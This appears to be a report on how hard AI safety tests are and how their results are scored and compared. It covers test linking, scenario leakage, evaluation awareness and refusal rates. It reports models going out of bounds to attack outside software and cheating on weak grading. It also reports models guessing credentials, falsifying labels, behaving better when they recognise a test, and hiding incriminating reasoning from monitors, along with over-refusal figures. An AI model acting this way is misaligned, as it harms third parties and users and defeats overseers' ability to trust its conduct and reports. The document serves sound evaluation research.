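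Zero Energy is the AI Security Institute's hardest range so far. The Institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," in a post quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

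The range went from never solved to always solved between one model and the next. This was the first time the Institute had used it, so it had no long record of resisting attack. The Institute also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompting, so "never solved" describes that model under the limits of the test.

Results this extreme show only that the range's difficulty lies somewhere between the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and that of GPT-6 Astra. They also can't separate the two stronger models, because even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 22%. Effort still separates them, as it did for attackers in earlier sections. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

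A misconfiguration also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had no login details, but in effect they started as an attacker who already has a foothold. The range they solved was therefore easier than the one the Institute had designed, though how much easier is unknown.

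The error doesn't undermine the comparison between the three models if all of them had the same head start, but the label "hardest range" describes a design that no model has yet faced. In the next version, the Institute plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold. If a new model then fails from the outside, that would not show that it is weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. To compare the two, the Institute would have to run GPT-6.2 Astra from the outside as well, which would also show how much the error had mattered.

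### Linking an old test to a new one

Testers have to replace scenarios that have become too easy, and then need a way to compare results from the old and new tests. The usual method in educational testing is to keep some items in both.

Every IRT fit sets its own zero, normally at the average ability of the models in that fit. Suppose a tester calibrates one test on last year's models and a revised test on this year's, with 20 scenarios in common. The shared scenarios have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old scale and −0.5 in the new fit. If the scenarios themselves haven't changed, the zero must have moved. This year's models are safer on average, so the same scenarios look easier beside them. The correction is

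0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.7

and the tester adds 0.7 to every difficulty and every θ in the new fit. A new scenario with a difficulty of 1.1 goes to 1.8 on the old scale, and a model with a θ of 0.3 goes to 1.0. The average new model goes from 0 to 0.7, which is the improvement since last year.

Adding a constant is enough if the unit is the same size in both fits. The unit is normally the standard deviation of the models' abilities, so it can differ between fits. If this year's models are more alike in ability, the unit is smaller and the shared scenarios look further apart. For example, if the shared scenarios' difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.0 on the old scale and 1.25 in the new fit, the tester first multiplies the new values by 1.0 / 1.25 = 0.8, which brings the shared average to −0.4, and then adds 0.6 to reach 0.2. The scenario at 1.1 ends up at 1.48, instead of the 1.8 that adding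 a constant alone would give. The tester must also divide each discrimination by 0.8 to keep the predicted pass rates the same.

Using more shared scenarios also makes the correction more precise. If each difficulty has a standard error of 0.3 in each fit, and the errors are independent, the correction has a standard error of about 0.2 with five shared scenarios and 0.1 with 20. Errors build up when a tester links tests year after year. Four links with a standard error of 0.1 each leave a standard error of about 0.2 between the newest test and the original.

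### When the link breaks

The method relies on the shared scenarios keeping their difficulty, and old public scenarios are the ones most likely to lose it. Here are five shared scenarios, one of which has leaked into the training data of the new models:

| Shared scenario | Old scale | New fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.7 | 0.7 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
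| D | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| E (leaked) | 1.2 | −1.5 | 2.7 |
| Average | 0.2 | −0.9 | 1.1 |

Using the averages, the tester would add 1.1 instead of 0.7, and every new model would look 0.4 units safer than it is. This mistake is easy to catch because E is clearly different from the other four, and leaving E out gives the right correction.

A leak that affects all the shared scenarios equally is much worse, because no single scenario stands out. IRT predictions depend only on the gap between θ and b. If training on known attacks had made every shared scenario 0.7 easier and the models were otherwise no safer, the new fit would be the same as if the models had really improved by 0.7. The tester would report an improvement that never happened and rate every new scenario 0.7 too hard. The results in *The Attacker Moves Second* make this a realistic worry, since several of the defences tested there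 were trained on known attacks.

The link can also fail when the shared scenarios measure a different ability from the rest. Suppose the shared scenarios are all harmful requests, which look easier this year because models have become stricter. The stricter models are worse than the old ones at answering harmless requests properly, so adding 0.7 to their θ on those requests would move it in the wrong direction. A tester who keeps separate scales needs shared scenarios and a separate correction for each scale.

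Saturated scenarios make poor links because their difficulty is hard to estimate. If 99% of models pass a scenario, the estimate depends on a few failures and could be off by a unit or more.

A scenario can also change while its text stays the same. An agent with a longer time limit or a new tool faces a different task, and a new judge can turn failures into passes. If the Institute corrects the starting access in Zero Energy, the old and new versions won't count as a shared item, even though the network is otherwise the same.

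### Private scenarios and fixed reference models

Keeping the shared scenarios private removes the most obvious cause of drift, because a model can't learn from prompts that nobody has published. But when a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every prompt in the test, so the tester needs an agreement that the company won't train on them. Private scenarios can also become easier if the developer trains on public attacks of the same type. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether some of the "harmful" prompts are harmless. Publishing retired scenarios would at least let them check later.

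Reference models help testers tell whether a new model is safer or the scenarios are easier. A tester keeps unchanged copies of several older open-weight models, whose abilities on the old scale are already known. The tester also runs these models on each new set of scenarios and uses the results to place the new scenarios on the old scale, so the old and new sets don't need to share any items.

This also tests whether a model is familiar with the old scenarios. Suppose a new model's estimated θ is 2.0 from the old public scenarios and 1.3 from new private ones, both on the old scale. If the two sets measure the same ability, the extra 0.7 probably comes from training on the old scenarios or similar ones. The lower estimate better predicts how the model will handle an attack it hasn't seen.

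Testing a few reference models gives little information about how hard any one scenario is, because each model either passes or fails it, and repeat runs add little if the model responds the same way every time. Reference models are more useful for comparing whole sets of scenarios. If a reference model passes 60% of the old scenarios and 45% of the new ones, the new set is harder for that model. If several reference models also do worse on the new set, that is fairly strong evidence that it is harder overall.

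The reference models must also stay the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that hosting companies can change how they run a model without changing its name. They propose comparing a model's responses with a stored record of its earlier ones. In a test on 16 hosted models with 500 items each, the method correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. Testers can avoid most of this risk by running the weights on their own machines, with fixed settings and a fixed judge.

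Reference models eventually become too weak to be useful. If they all fail a new scenario, the tester learns only that the scenario is too hard for them, much as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures set no upper limit on the difficulty of Zero Energy. The tester therefore has to add stronger reference models while the older ones can still pass some scenarios, so that old and new models take the same test at least once.

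## Should scenarios be as hard as possible or match real use?

When testers replace scenarios that are no longer useful, they can choose the hardest cases they can find or sample real use. Hard cases help testers find the worst a model will do and distinguish between strong models that all pass the ordinary cases. A sample of real use lets testers estimate how often the model will fail once deployed. People often interpret a score from one kind of test as if it came from the other.

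### Three failures in a million

Suppose a model fails 30% of the time when a user spends an hour pressuring it with a false emergency, and users do this in one of every 100,000 conversations. The model will then fail this way in three of every million conversations. Using the 30% as a forecast for ordinary use would overestimate the failure rate by a factor of 100,000.

A test that matches real use can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in three of every million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has only a 3% chance of including one. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300 of these failures daily, which matters a lot if each one helps somebody build a weapon.

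The two kinds of test can also rank models differently:

| | Failure rate on the hard scenarios | Failure rate in all other conversations | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 30% | 0.01% | 3 + 100 = 103 |
| Model D | 10% | 0.03% | 1 + 300 = 301 |

Model D looks three times as safe on the hard set but fails about three times as often in use. A buyer might still prefer D if failures on the hard scenarios are catastrophic and the other failures are trivial.

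Hard sets are popular partly because testers need fewer scenarios to detect a difference between models. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between C and D, a tester needs about 60 hard scenarios per model, compared with about 78,000 ordinary conversations.

A tester could run only the hard scenarios and multiply the failure rate by how often such cases occur in real use. This works if the test scenarios are typical of the one in 100,000 real cases that are hard. But red-teamers tend to keep the attacks that work best, and real attackers may also start to use those attacks more often.

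### How developers choose now

OpenAI relies heavily on hard cases. It introduced its main set of difficult conversations because earlier tests in the same categories had become "relatively saturated". For GPT-6 Astra, it also retired two tests of prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking. Scores on its newer tests are also nearing the maximum. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts in one of them, up from 96.23%. A harder outside benchmark, from the testing company Gray Swan, is not yet saturated. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

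OpenAI attaches warnings to many of these results. It says its tests for users under 18 "should not be interpreted as estimates of how frequently these behaviors occur" in typical use. It tests for factual errors using conversations in which users had flagged one, and expects much higher error rates than in ordinary traffic.

To get an estimate closer to real use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, had the new model write that turn, and used another model to simulate the tools. A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, defined as actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged 73 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra.

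Here are those results beside three of the company's deliberately difficult tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Works around a barrier during an office task | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a forbidden target when a hacking problem is very hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in a workplace app | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Seriously misbehaves in replayed staff tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

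The failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol are hundreds of times higher in the first two rows than in the last. Failures fell by more than two thirds on all three hard tests, but only by about half on the replayed tasks. The rows measure different behaviour, so the improvement need not be the same in each, but a customer who saw only the hard tests could easily expect too much of the new model. GPT-6 Astra also did worse in one way on the replayed tasks, where the monitor flagged it more often for searching for login details.

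Because the earlier part of each conversation is fixed, the replay can't catch a model that goes wrong gradually over many turns. OpenAI's staff also use the model differently from its customers. More worryingly, the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning to identify misbehaviour, and OpenAI found elsewhere that GPT-6 Astra puts less incriminating information there than its predecessor did. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing misbehaviour.

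Hard sets are also biased against the older models used to choose their cases. Suppose two equally robust models each fail 100 of 1,000 candidate attacks, and 40 of those failures are the same. If the tester builds a set from the old model's 100 failures, the old model passes none of them and the new one passes 60. A set built from the new model's failures would give the reverse result. OpenAI generated its fixed jailbreak prompts by telling attacker models to break earlier GPT models, and it says that the older models' lower scores are "expected". The gap between generations on such a set is therefore poor evidence of how much safety has improved. Choosing attacks that worked on a third model would be fairer to both.

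Anthropic has also moved towards harder tests. Claude Opus 4.5 responded safely to 99.78% of the harmful requests in its standard test, and the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* described that test as saturated. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) added "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of its safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a safe-response rate of 94.67% for harmful requests sent without a system prompt (a product's standing instructions to its model). The large drop from the older model's 99.78% doesn't show that the newer model is less safe, because Anthropic updates the test between releases and says its grading is deliberately conservative. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 declined to give a dose for injecting a drug but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic failed that answer, but a developer with a different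 policy might have passed it.

The same card reports very different scores on suicide and self-harm, depending on how the model was tested. Claude Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.30% of single messages that might indicate risk, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of long conversations in which another model played a user with a persona and tactics written by policy experts. The two tests use different grading standards, and the 14-point margin of error on the second suggests that it included only about 50 conversations. Still, a tester who had used only single messages would have found almost nothing to fix. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer product, the score on long conversations rose to 94%.

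Anthropic also runs an automated audit in which one model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions. Anthropic warns that the scenarios are "not drawn from the distribution of real deployments" and treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models. Its evidence about real use comes from monitoring its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Anthropic detected the model working around safety controls or starting helper agents with permission checks switched off.

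Google publishes less about how often its models fail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* report automated safety results as changes from an earlier model. A two-point gain could mean going from 90% to 92%, which removes a fifth of the failures, or from 97% to 99%, which removes two thirds. Readers can tell whether the model improved or got worse, but they can't estimate how often it fails on either hard or ordinary cases.

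### When the model can tell it is a test

A model may recognize a scenario as a test if it contains too many convenient details, such as a boss threatening to replace the model, a deadline in ten minutes, and a file called "admin passwords" in its working folder. Adding pressure makes misbehavior more tempting if the model treats the scenario as real, but also makes the scenario less believable.

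Making a scenario more extreme can lower the measured failure rate if the model then recognises the test more often. Suppose a model fails a plain scenario 20% of the time when it takes the scenario as real and 5% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test in 10% of runs, its overall failure rate is 18.5%. In an extreme version, it fails 40% of the time when it takes the scenario as real and still 5% when it recognises a test. But it now recognises the test in 80% of runs, so its overall failure rate drops to 12%.

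*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The task gave models a chance to cheat. When peralice told them at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

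This was a few days' work on one environment, which peralice chose because the change of wording seemed especially revealing there. peralice describes the results as tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from letting it work that out. But a second comparison supports the same conclusion. Across a larger set of planted temptations, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice concluded that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 does. If so, most of its apparent advantage came from recognising traps.

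Anthropic measures evaluation awareness partly with tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way this shifted those choices, or by how much.

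The objection is a good one, because the 43% can't be used to correct an audit's results without this information. Suppose a model misbehaved in 2% of an audit's transcripts. If every failure came from the 57% where awareness played no part, the rate among those would be 3.5%, so the audit might understate the problem by a factor of less than two. But this assumes that the two groups of scenarios were equally tempting. If the model recognised mainly the most tempting ones, the true rate could be much higher.

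Models seem less likely to suspect a test when it is based on real work. In the replayed staff tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning 9.6% of the time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found them in 41.1% of samples from its own artificial scenarios, and in 50.6% when the model reasoned for longest. The two organisations may have counted awareness differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The replay was also not perfectly realistic. When a judge model was asked to pick the real version from the original and GPT-6 Astra's simulation, it chose the simulation 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

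To check whether GPT-6 Astra behaved better because it knew it was being tested, OpenAI excluded every task where either model had voiced that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer on all the tasks. This suggests that voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement, but a model may not mention what it has noticed. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the developer's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so, and predicts that later models will do this more.

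Apollo was cautious about its own results for the same reason. In one of its scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because Astra often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had little time for testing.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. The AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In some runs, the model attacked open-source software outside the challenge, for example by writing malicious code and inventing identities to get it accepted. It often considered that everything might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. However,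 the Institute notes that in earlier real incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting out of bounds. A model that excuses its actions this way is dangerous when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

Making every scenario undetectable may be impossible, and realism has drawbacks. Anthropic seeds some of its audits with real internal sessions, but only sparingly, because too many can make an audit too specific to one situation, and because a session produced by one model may look odd to the next. The company says it wants its models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test. Testers can check this by running matched versions of a scenario with and without signs that it is artificial, as peralice did with versions that differed by a single line.

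### Scenarios with no way out

Another objection to elaborate scenarios is that the designer can force a failure by closing off every good option. For example, an agent that controls a hospital's power supply might have to cut off one of two wards. If the judge counts either choice as harmful and doing nothing as negligent, every model fails, and the result reflects only how the scenario was designed. The problem is milder when testers keep changing a scenario until some model misbehaves. OpenAI "repeatedly revised" one test to draw out bad behaviour. In that test, agents found a message board full of improper instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of samples. That figure depends partly on how long the designers kept revising.

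The usual reply is that an agent can fail the task without failing the test. An agent that can't finish a sales report without a colleague's password can still stop and say so. Situations like this, where success is blocked but a safe response remains, are common in real work. OpenAI had practical reasons to test them, since it says that very difficult hacking problems were central to a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its test with forbidden targets uses the hardest problems from the same collection, some of which may be impossible. GPT-6 Astra solved 1.3% of them legitimately and never attacked the forbidden targets, so good behaviour was possible.

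Contrived scenarios can also expose habits that a model learned in training. Anthropic noticed that some of its training tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, and rewarded models that guessed one. It then built a test with the same obstacle in other software. Every production Claude model tried to guess or find login details in every run, and in about 20% of runs Claude Mythos 5.1 tried something more extreme. The test showed that the habit had spread beyond the training tasks. Anthropic audited its computer-use training tasks, found that about half encouraged or allowed cheating, and withdrew those for the time being.

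The reply does not justify the hospital scenario, where no response is safe. A designer can avoid that mistake by writing down at least one passing response before running the test. For its workplace tests, which use ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, OpenAI says that "Each task still has a safe route to completion." This is stricter than requiring only that the agent be free to give up. Under this standard, a failure can't be excused on the grounds that the model had to choose between being useful and being safe, but the tests leave out tasks that real agents encounter and can't complete safely.

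Designers can also measure how much a failure depends on one feature of the setup. When the AI Security Institute's instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, GPT-6 Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Most of the failures therefore depended on unclear instructions. The first result is still a reason to worry if real instructions are likely to be unclear, but readers who think that version was unfair can use the second.

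### The harmless half of the test

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on any set of harmful requests, however hard, so a tester also needs a matched set of harmless requests that the model should answer.

Anthropic's harmful and harmless sets cover the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table gives results for the models alone, the models with the system prompt from claude.ai (Anthropic's consumer product), and the program that refuses everything.

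| | Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
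| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A program that refuses every request would score best on harmful requests alone. Without the system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 looks two points safer than Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests, but it also refuses more harmless ones. Claude Fable 5.1 does better on both kinds of request when the system prompt is included.

Using both sets also helps explain a change in a single score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested, and refused malicious ones at the lowest. A tester who used only one set would rank it best or worst of the group, depending on the set, but the two results together suggest that the model is more willing to help with everything.

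Even these small refusal rates matter, because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. Suppose users send 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects for each harmful one, and that the test rates hold in real use. For every million harmless requests, adding the system prompt to Claude Fable 5.1 would prevent about 49 harmful responses and cause 3,400 needless refusals, or about 70 for each harmful response prevented. That may be worthwhile if the harm is serious. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* argues that once the harmful-request test is saturated, harmless refusals become "the real test". Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on that measure than Claude Sonnet 4.5, refusing 0.23% of harmless requests compared with 0.05%.

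The harmless requests need to be difficult too. If the harmful set is about poisons and the harmless set is about cake recipes, a crude filter that blocks the word "poison" will pass both. It will also block a parent asking about poisoning because their child has swallowed bleach. Anthropic describes its single-message prompts as clearly harmful or clearly benign, so a refusal rate of 0% on the benign prompts shows that Claude Fable 5.1 handles the clear cases. Borderline requests need a separate test because they are the ones an overcautious model is most likely to refuse by mistake.

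Testers should also run the harmless set on the product people will use, with every safeguard switched on. Anthropic ran the tests in the table without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Claude Fable 5 refused at most 0.59% of harmless requests in those tests, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge. The questions differ from those in Anthropic's set, but the production safeguards, which block some work in biology and cybersecurity, probably cause much of the gap.

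Tests of agents need harmless counterparts as well. For the scenario with a colleague's login, the tester could add a version in which the user has set up a shared login for this purpose. An agent that stops only in the original version is responding to whether it has permission to use the login, while one that stops in both may stop whenever a password is involved.

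## One adjusted score or results by difficulty level?

Suppose a tester runs 200 red-team scenarios on an office agent, with one attempt at each. The tester sorted the scenarios by difficulty beforehand, and the agent gets these results:

| Difficulty | Scenarios | Passed | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 78 | 97.5% | 91% to 99% |
| Medium | 70 | 60 | 86% | 76% to 92% |
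| Hard | 50 | 28 | 56% | 42% to 69% |
| All | 200 | 166 | 83% | 77% to 88% |

Publishing only the 83% would be a poor choice, because it depends on the mix of easy, medium and hard scenarios. With 50 easy, 70 medium and 80 hard scenarios, the same agent's expected score would be about 77%. The tester could instead publish an ability score, the pass rate for each difficulty band, or a list of the 34 failures.

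### An ability score

To calculate an ability score, the tester needs difficulty values estimated from other models' responses. Suppose these values are −1.2 for every easy scenario, 0 for every medium one and 1 for every hard one, and every scenario has a discrimination of 1.5. The ability θ that best fits 166 passes is then about 1.2, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 1.5.

This format suits ranking models, even when they took different scenarios, as in the opening example, provided that both sets are on one scale.

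The adjusted score doesn't show which difficulty levels an agent failed at. Suppose a second agent passes 72 easy, 58 medium and 36 hard scenarios. Its total is also 166, and when every scenario has the same discrimination, θ depends only on the total, so both agents get 1.2. But the second agent failed eight easy scenarios, while the first failed two. If the easy scenarios resemble daily work, the second agent will fail about four times as often in that work. A person-fit check would flag the second agent's pattern of results, but readers can't run one if they have only the score.

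### Pass rates by band

From the table, a reader can see that 22 of the 34 failures were on hard scenarios and recalculate the total for a different mix of difficulties. For a company that expects 95% easy cases, 4% medium and 1% hard, the pass rate would be 96.6% if the scenarios in each band are typical of the cases it will meet.

The results in the table are somewhat less precise than a single score. The hard band has only 50 scenarios, so its margin of error is about 14 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 380 hard scenarios.

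The bands are most useful for tracking one model, partly because the tester can give each version the same scenarios. Suppose the next version passes 33 of the 50 hard scenarios, a gain of 10 points. If the tester treats the two results as separate samples, the margin of error on the gain is 19 points. If the tester instead compares the results scenario by scenario and finds that seven failures became passes and two passes became failures, the margin is about 11 points, because the other 41 scenarios gave the same result both times. The gain could still be luck, but the second method measures it much more precisely from the same runs.

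A tester can also abuse the bands by moving scenarios between them after seeing the results. If the tester moves eight of the failed medium scenarios into the hard band, the medium pass rate rises from 86% to 97%. The hard pass rate falls to 48%, which readers may excuse because the scenarios are hard. The overall pass rate stays at 83%. The tester should therefore fix the bands before the test and publish who set them.

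Difficulty labels can also be wrong when people assign them honestly. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its work on statistical models for AI evaluation, compares question-writers' difficulty labels for GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, with difficulty estimated from the answers of 22 language models. The two were only weakly related, and questions labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level had nearly the same median difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

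### A list of failures

Suppose that in 33 of the 34 failures the agent forwarded a harmless message to a stranger, and in the other it deleted the customer database. A pass rate counts all 34 failures equally. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects to standard accuracy scores because they treat a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as the same kind of failure.

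A list of an agent's failures matters most when a company is deciding whether to release the agent. The company might refuse to release an agent that has deleted a database even once, whatever the agent's pass rate, and engineers can use the description of the failure to look for a fix.

But without a rate, a reader can't tell whether the 34 failures came from 200 attempts or 20,000. Comparing the lengths of two models' lists would be a mistake, since one may be longer only because testers searched harder. A release decision should draw on the band table as well as the list, because a mild failure that happens every day can also be a reason to delay release.

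Even then, the results may not be enough to decide whether to release the agent. If the company had required a true pass rate of at least 60% on hard scenarios, the interval from 42% to 69% would include rates both above and below that threshold.

### Fifty scenarios run ten times are still fifty scenarios

The tester might try to narrow that interval by running each hard scenario ten times. If 280 of the 500 runs pass, the rate is still 56%, and a formula that treats all 500 as independent gives a margin of only 4 points.

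Runs of the same scenario aren't independent, because they share its peculiarities. If a fake email works because the sender's name looks like the chief executive's, it will probably work again on the next run. In the extreme case where the agent always passes the same 28 scenarios and always fails the other 22, the nine extra runs of each scenario give no new information about other hard scenarios.

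The variance of a single result is p(1 − p), where p is the overall pass rate. Part of it, B, comes from differences between scenarios, and the rest, W, comes from inconsistency within each one. With n scenarios and m runs of each, the variance of the measured pass rate is

B/n + W/(nm)

More runs reduce only the second term. If ρ is the share of the variance that lies between scenarios, this is the same as multiplying the variance from the naive formula by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For the hard band:

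| Share of variance between scenarios (ρ) | How the agent behaves | Margin of error, 50 scenarios run 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has the same 56% chance on every scenario | ±4 points |
| 0.5 | Finds some scenarios much harder than others | ±10 points |
| 1 | Always passes or always fails each scenario | ±14 points |

In the middle row, even unlimited runs would leave a margin of nearly 10 points. Running 100 different hard scenarios once each would give the same margin.

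NIST calls performance on exactly the questions in the test benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider population of similar questions generalized accuracy. The calculation needs its first term, B/n, if the claim is about hard attacks in general. If the claim is only about these 50 scenarios, that term drops out and the margin in the middle row falls to 3 points. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a particular test even when the evidence is too weak to say that they differ on similar questions.

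The value of ρ varies between tests, so a tester has to estimate it. NIST compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Results varied more from question to question on word problems about simple tables, while the models were less consistent in repeated answers to the same question on problems about logical fallacies. Repeated runs would therefore add more information on the fallacy problems.

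Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or fails unpredictably, which one run per task can't show. Princeton University points out in its comment that consistent failures make an agent easier to fix or restrict. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times.

Scenarios can also be related. Suppose the tester wrote ten stories and made five versions of each by changing names and deadlines. If results within a story have a correlation of 0.4, the variance of the estimated rate is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 times as large as for unrelated scenarios. The 50 hard scenarios then give about as much information as 19 unrelated ones, and the interval widens to roughly 34% to 78%. Readers can't work this out if the report gives only the number of scenarios.

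### What current guidance covers

Much of the recent guidance would help with these statistical problems, but little of it deals with reporting difficulty.

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models, described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the Princeton University comment, the draft covers uncertainty from repeated runs and from the choice of items. It also advises evaluators to consider publishing results for each item beside the averages, and to qualify their claims. A newer NIST draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift, or how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task.

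The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies that includes the UK AI Security Institute, published its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), in July. The guidance advises evaluators choosing a benchmark to check its intended difficulty and whether its range suits the purpose. It also calls for intervals, repeated trials, judges checked against people, and a note of any evaluation awareness that models express. However, it doesn't cover red-team testing, tests of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results, so most of the tests discussed here fall outside it.

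*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed checklist, written for reports on chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria, including the threat model, the number of items and runs, the judge's agreement with people, and the scores that would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability. None of them deals specifically with difficulty. The closest is a request for an example question, for which developers get full credit only if they also state whether the question is typical in difficulty and relevance to the threat. In their model answer, McCaslin and colleagues place the example at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

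STREAM's first version doesn't cover red-teaming either, though it says many of its criteria should carry over. The tester could meet every criterion in the fictional test and still publish 83% without saying that a quarter of the scenarios were hard.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes broader questions that a tester could answer with a difficulty table. They cover a score's floor and ceiling, how the overall result relates to subgroup results, and whether the uncertainty estimate accounts for clusters or repeated runs.

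### How published reports measure up

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. All three reports came out before STREAM, so this was a check of existing reporting habits. Reed and colleagues chose them for their detail, so other developers' reports were probably worse.

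Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one of the three reports, but individual tests were documented much less thoroughly. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23. None of the reports gave an example question, so readers couldn't judge difficulty that way either.

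For example, OpenAI tested o3 and its older model o1 on a set of virology problems where the model had to choose one correct answer, and both scored 59%. The test's designers later used their recommended version, which requires the model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version had stopped separating the models. That may be right, although 59% is a low score for that to happen at, and the two versions had slightly different questions. Either way, a reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress on a dangerous skill, while the harder version showed some.

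More recent reports contain some of the missing information. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra explains where its difficult conversations came from and gives success rates for some attacks at several numbers of attempts, but it doesn't report how much harder these conversations are than ordinary ones. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 comes closer to reporting results by difficulty level, because it gives separate results for single messages about self-harm and for long conversations, which are almost like an easy level and a hard one.

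The strongest part of the AI Security Institute's report on Zero Energy is its account of the test conditions, including the setup error. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk, has a similar policy of saying publicly when it had too little access to a model to test it properly.

### Cost, attackers and training to the test

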